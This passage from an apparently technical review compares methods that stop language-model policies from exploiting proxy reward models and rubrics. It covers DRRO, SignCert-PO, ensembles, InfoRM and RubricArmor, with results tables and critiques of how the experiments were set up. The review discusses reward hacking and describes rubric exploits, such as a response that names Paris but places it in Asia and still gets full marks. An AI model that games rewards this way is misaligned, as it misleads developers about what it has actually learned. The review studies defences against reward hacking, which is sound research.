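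The main version spreads the bonus over all G sampled responses to a prompt. Response k receives

r_k + δ · G · w_k · p_k,

where p_k is its probability relative to the others in the group, and w_k is proportional to e^((r_k − δp_k)/τ)/p_k. The weights w_k add up to 1, and here τ controls how widely the bonus spreads. The budget δ grows with the KL divergence, because the reward model is likely to be less reliable as the policy drifts. This KL term only sets the size of the bonus and does not penalise the policy.

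### Plain training ahead of the ensembles

Wang and colleagues tested DRRO with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, trained for 300 updates on prompts from conversations. The proxy reward model had 184 million parameters. It was fine-tuned on labels from a larger gold model and agreed with that model on 85.7 per cent of pairs. The results are averages over five seeds, and each reward is given as a gain over the starting policy.

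| Method | Peak gold gain | Proxy gain at the peak | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, main version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| DRRO, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
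| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |

DRRO beat GRPO by 0.16, while every other robust method did worse than plain training. The simpler version of DRRO also did worse than PPO and GRPO. The table doesn't show how much results varied between seeds, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 0.16 lead is.

These results conflict with the favourable ones that Coste and colleagues reported for ensembles and Miao and colleagues for InfoRM. Small scale doesn't fully explain the conflict, because most of Coste and colleagues' reward models had only 44 million parameters. The way Wang and colleagues built the competing methods probably matters more, because it gave their single proxy a head start over an ensemble of five weak reward models. The proxy started from an existing reward model, which they fine-tuned on 20,000 pairs. The five ensemble members started from small general-purpose language encoders and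 had only one pass through the same kind of data.

The InfoRM result is even harder to interpret. In Miao and colleagues' method, the policy trains on a reward produced by the bottleneck. In this experiment, the policy trained on the ordinary proxy reward minus 0.01 times a penalty computed by a separate small InfoRM model. The score of 0.87 is evidence against that penalty, but not against training a policy on InfoRM's reward.

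All the runs also used a KL penalty of zero, whereas Coste and colleagues' ensembles needed a small penalty to stop over-optimisation completely. The table reports only each method's peak performance, so it doesn't show whether a method avoided a later decline, which was an important advantage of ensembles in earlier work.

Tuning may also have widened the gap. Wang and colleagues describe a search over 25 settings for the version of DRRO whose budget grows, and further searches for fixed budgets, but no similar search for the other methods. Researchers usually know their own method best, so the favourable results for ensembles and InfoRM have the same weakness. Still, Ono and colleagues also found that an ensemble did worse than plain training on summaries, even with a KL penalty. Together, the two studies give good reason to doubt that an ensemble helps automatically, but neither shows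 that a well-built one does worse than DRRO.

### Extra models, data and training stages

Wang and colleagues argue that improving the reward model addresses "the right object" but typically requires "additional data, models, and/or training stages". This is true of ensembles, added preference pairs, adversarial training and repeated labelling, but much less true of methods that change the loss or architecture. ODIN and InfoRM, the second of which Wang and colleagues cite, each train one reward model once on the original comparisons, with a few extra layers. The claim is fair given the word "typically", but some robust reward models require hardly more than DRRO does.

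DRRO also uses a gold reward model that is stronger than the proxy. To choose a starting budget, Wang and colleagues recommend scoring a small set of responses with both models and measuring how much the scores differ. They then use the gold model to tune the remaining settings. In the experiments with a growing budget, the formula has no starting value, so the gold model may have been needed only for tuning.

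The stronger model never updates the policy directly, but the developer uses it to choose which version of DRRO to keep. The developer could instead train the policy against the stronger model, but that would take more computation because the model would have to score every response, whereas DRRO needs it only for calibration and tuning. Tuning can also take a lot of computation. A search over 25 settings with the 8-billion-parameter policy from the earlier cost estimates would take 4,800 GPU-hours, about seven times as much as Adv-RM with two adversarial rounds.

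The test also suggests that a sufficiently accurate reward model makes the safeguard unnecessary. When Wang and colleagues repeated it with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2 per cent of pairs, the methods performed similarly. The two models share an architecture, which may have raised their agreement, but the result is plausible because a more accurate proxy leaves fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

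### Why benchmark accuracy cannot settle the question

Picking the reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy and skipping policy runs saves a lot of computation, but equally accurate reward models can produce very different policies. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, regardless of the gap between their scores. Suppose two reward models rank every pair correctly, but one scores good responses 0.1 points above bad ones and the other scores them 1 point above. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1, the optimal policy under the first model writes a good response 2.7 times as often as a bad one that was equally likely before training. Under the second model, it does so about 22,000 times as often.

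Benchmark pairs also come from other models, so they can miss the unusual responses that a policy learns to write. Testing on the policy's own outputs removes this problem, but Ono and colleagues' results show that it can still mislead. The next table gives the reward model's average accuracy on those outputs during training and the policy's final win rate. All figures are percentages, and a higher percentile makes SignCert-PO more cautious.

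| Training | Pythia 1B, accuracy | Pythia 1B, win rate | Qwen 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen 1.5B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.9 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| SignCert-PO, 20th percentile | 60.3 | 30.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| SignCert-PO, 30th percentile | 62.1 | 49.8 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| SignCert-PO, 40th percentile | 62.8 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 |
| SignCert-PO, 50th percentile | 64.6 | 53.4 | 71.7 | 53.6 |

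For Qwen, the win rate fell each time accuracy rose. A cautious policy stays where the reward model is reliable, but it may also learn less. For Pythia, accuracy and win rate rose together until the last row. A developer who chose settings by accuracy would therefore pick the most cautious version of each model, which in neither case had the highest win rate.

In the same experiments, improving the reward model sometimes helped far more than the safeguard. Using five times as many preference pairs raised the Qwen policy's win rate under plain training from 66.9 to 94.5 per cent, even though the reward model's accuracy on the policy's outputs rose by only about one point. For Pythia, the win rate rose from 21.0 to 63.3 per cent, slightly above SignCert-PO's result with the original data.

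This setup favours adding data because the same gold model labelled the pairs and evaluated the policies. More pairs therefore trained the reward model to match the gold model's judgements, without the systematic errors that human labels can contain. If people labelled the additional 464,000 pairs at $0.10 to $1.30 each, they would cost about $46,000 to $600,000.

Accuracy helps rule out bad reward models, but the final choice requires training policies and having an outside judge evaluate them. Earlier examples also suggest this, including Tamber and colleagues' most heavily regularised reward model and InfoRM's collapse on mathematics.

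### Do rubrics avoid the problem?

Some developers replace the reward model's single score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the response meets. A rubric is easier to inspect than a learned reward. But it rewards only what its writers thought to include, as Baldo and colleagues point out, and a policy can still exploit whatever is missing.

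*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for a question about France's capital that checks only whether the answer names Paris. A response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

RubricArmor looks for gaps in a rubric before policy training. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, and a separate judge checks whether the flaw is real. A repair step then changes the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria remain. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no accepted change.

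Across nine sets of comparisons, Yang and colleagues' method averaged 77.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.1 for rubrics written in one step and 74.0 for the best competing method. When they kept the example responses but no longer asked for attacks, accuracy was 72.8 per cent, so deliberately searching for exploits added 4.3 points. They also report the best policy results in 13 of 15 settings, which is stronger evidence than accuracy alone.

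RubricArmor resembles adversarial reward modelling and shares its main weakness. The same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer, so if it misses a flaw, the rubric is not revised to address it. A successful round takes at least six language model calls, so seven such rounds would take at least 42 for one prompt. Developers who use rubrics have to make those robust instead of a reward model, but they still need someone or something that can recognise a bad answer.

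### Combining safeguards with a better reward model

Most of these safeguards can be combined with a robust reward model, because they only change what happens after it produces a score. PAR and DRRO don't need access to the reward model's internals, but SignCert-PO needs its hidden states and a linear last layer. SignCert-PO therefore suits a single reward model trained on better data, or one with averaged weights, better than an ensemble that uses the lowest of its members' scores.

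Ono and colleagues tested one such combination with off-policy corrected reward modelling, which retrains the reward model to keep it accurate on the policy's responses as the policy changes. The win rates below are from the summarising task with Pythia.

| | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 21.0 | 57.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.3 |

SignCert-PO or retraining alone brought most of the improvement. Adding retraining to SignCert-PO gained only 2.3 points, about as much as SignCert-PO's results varied between runs. The results with retraining also come from a single seed. The two methods seem to prevent largely the same failures here, so a developer may not need both.

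Coste and colleagues' combination of ensembles with a small KL penalty has clearer support, since the ensemble needed a much weaker penalty than a single reward model did. Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on known exploits and found that evolving penalties still helped. Fu and colleagues note that PAR can be combined with other defences, but their main comparison tests it as an alternative to WARM and ODIN. Wang and colleagues' main comparison likewise tests DRRO against ensembles and InfoRM, so it cannot show whether adding DRRO to a robust reward model would help.
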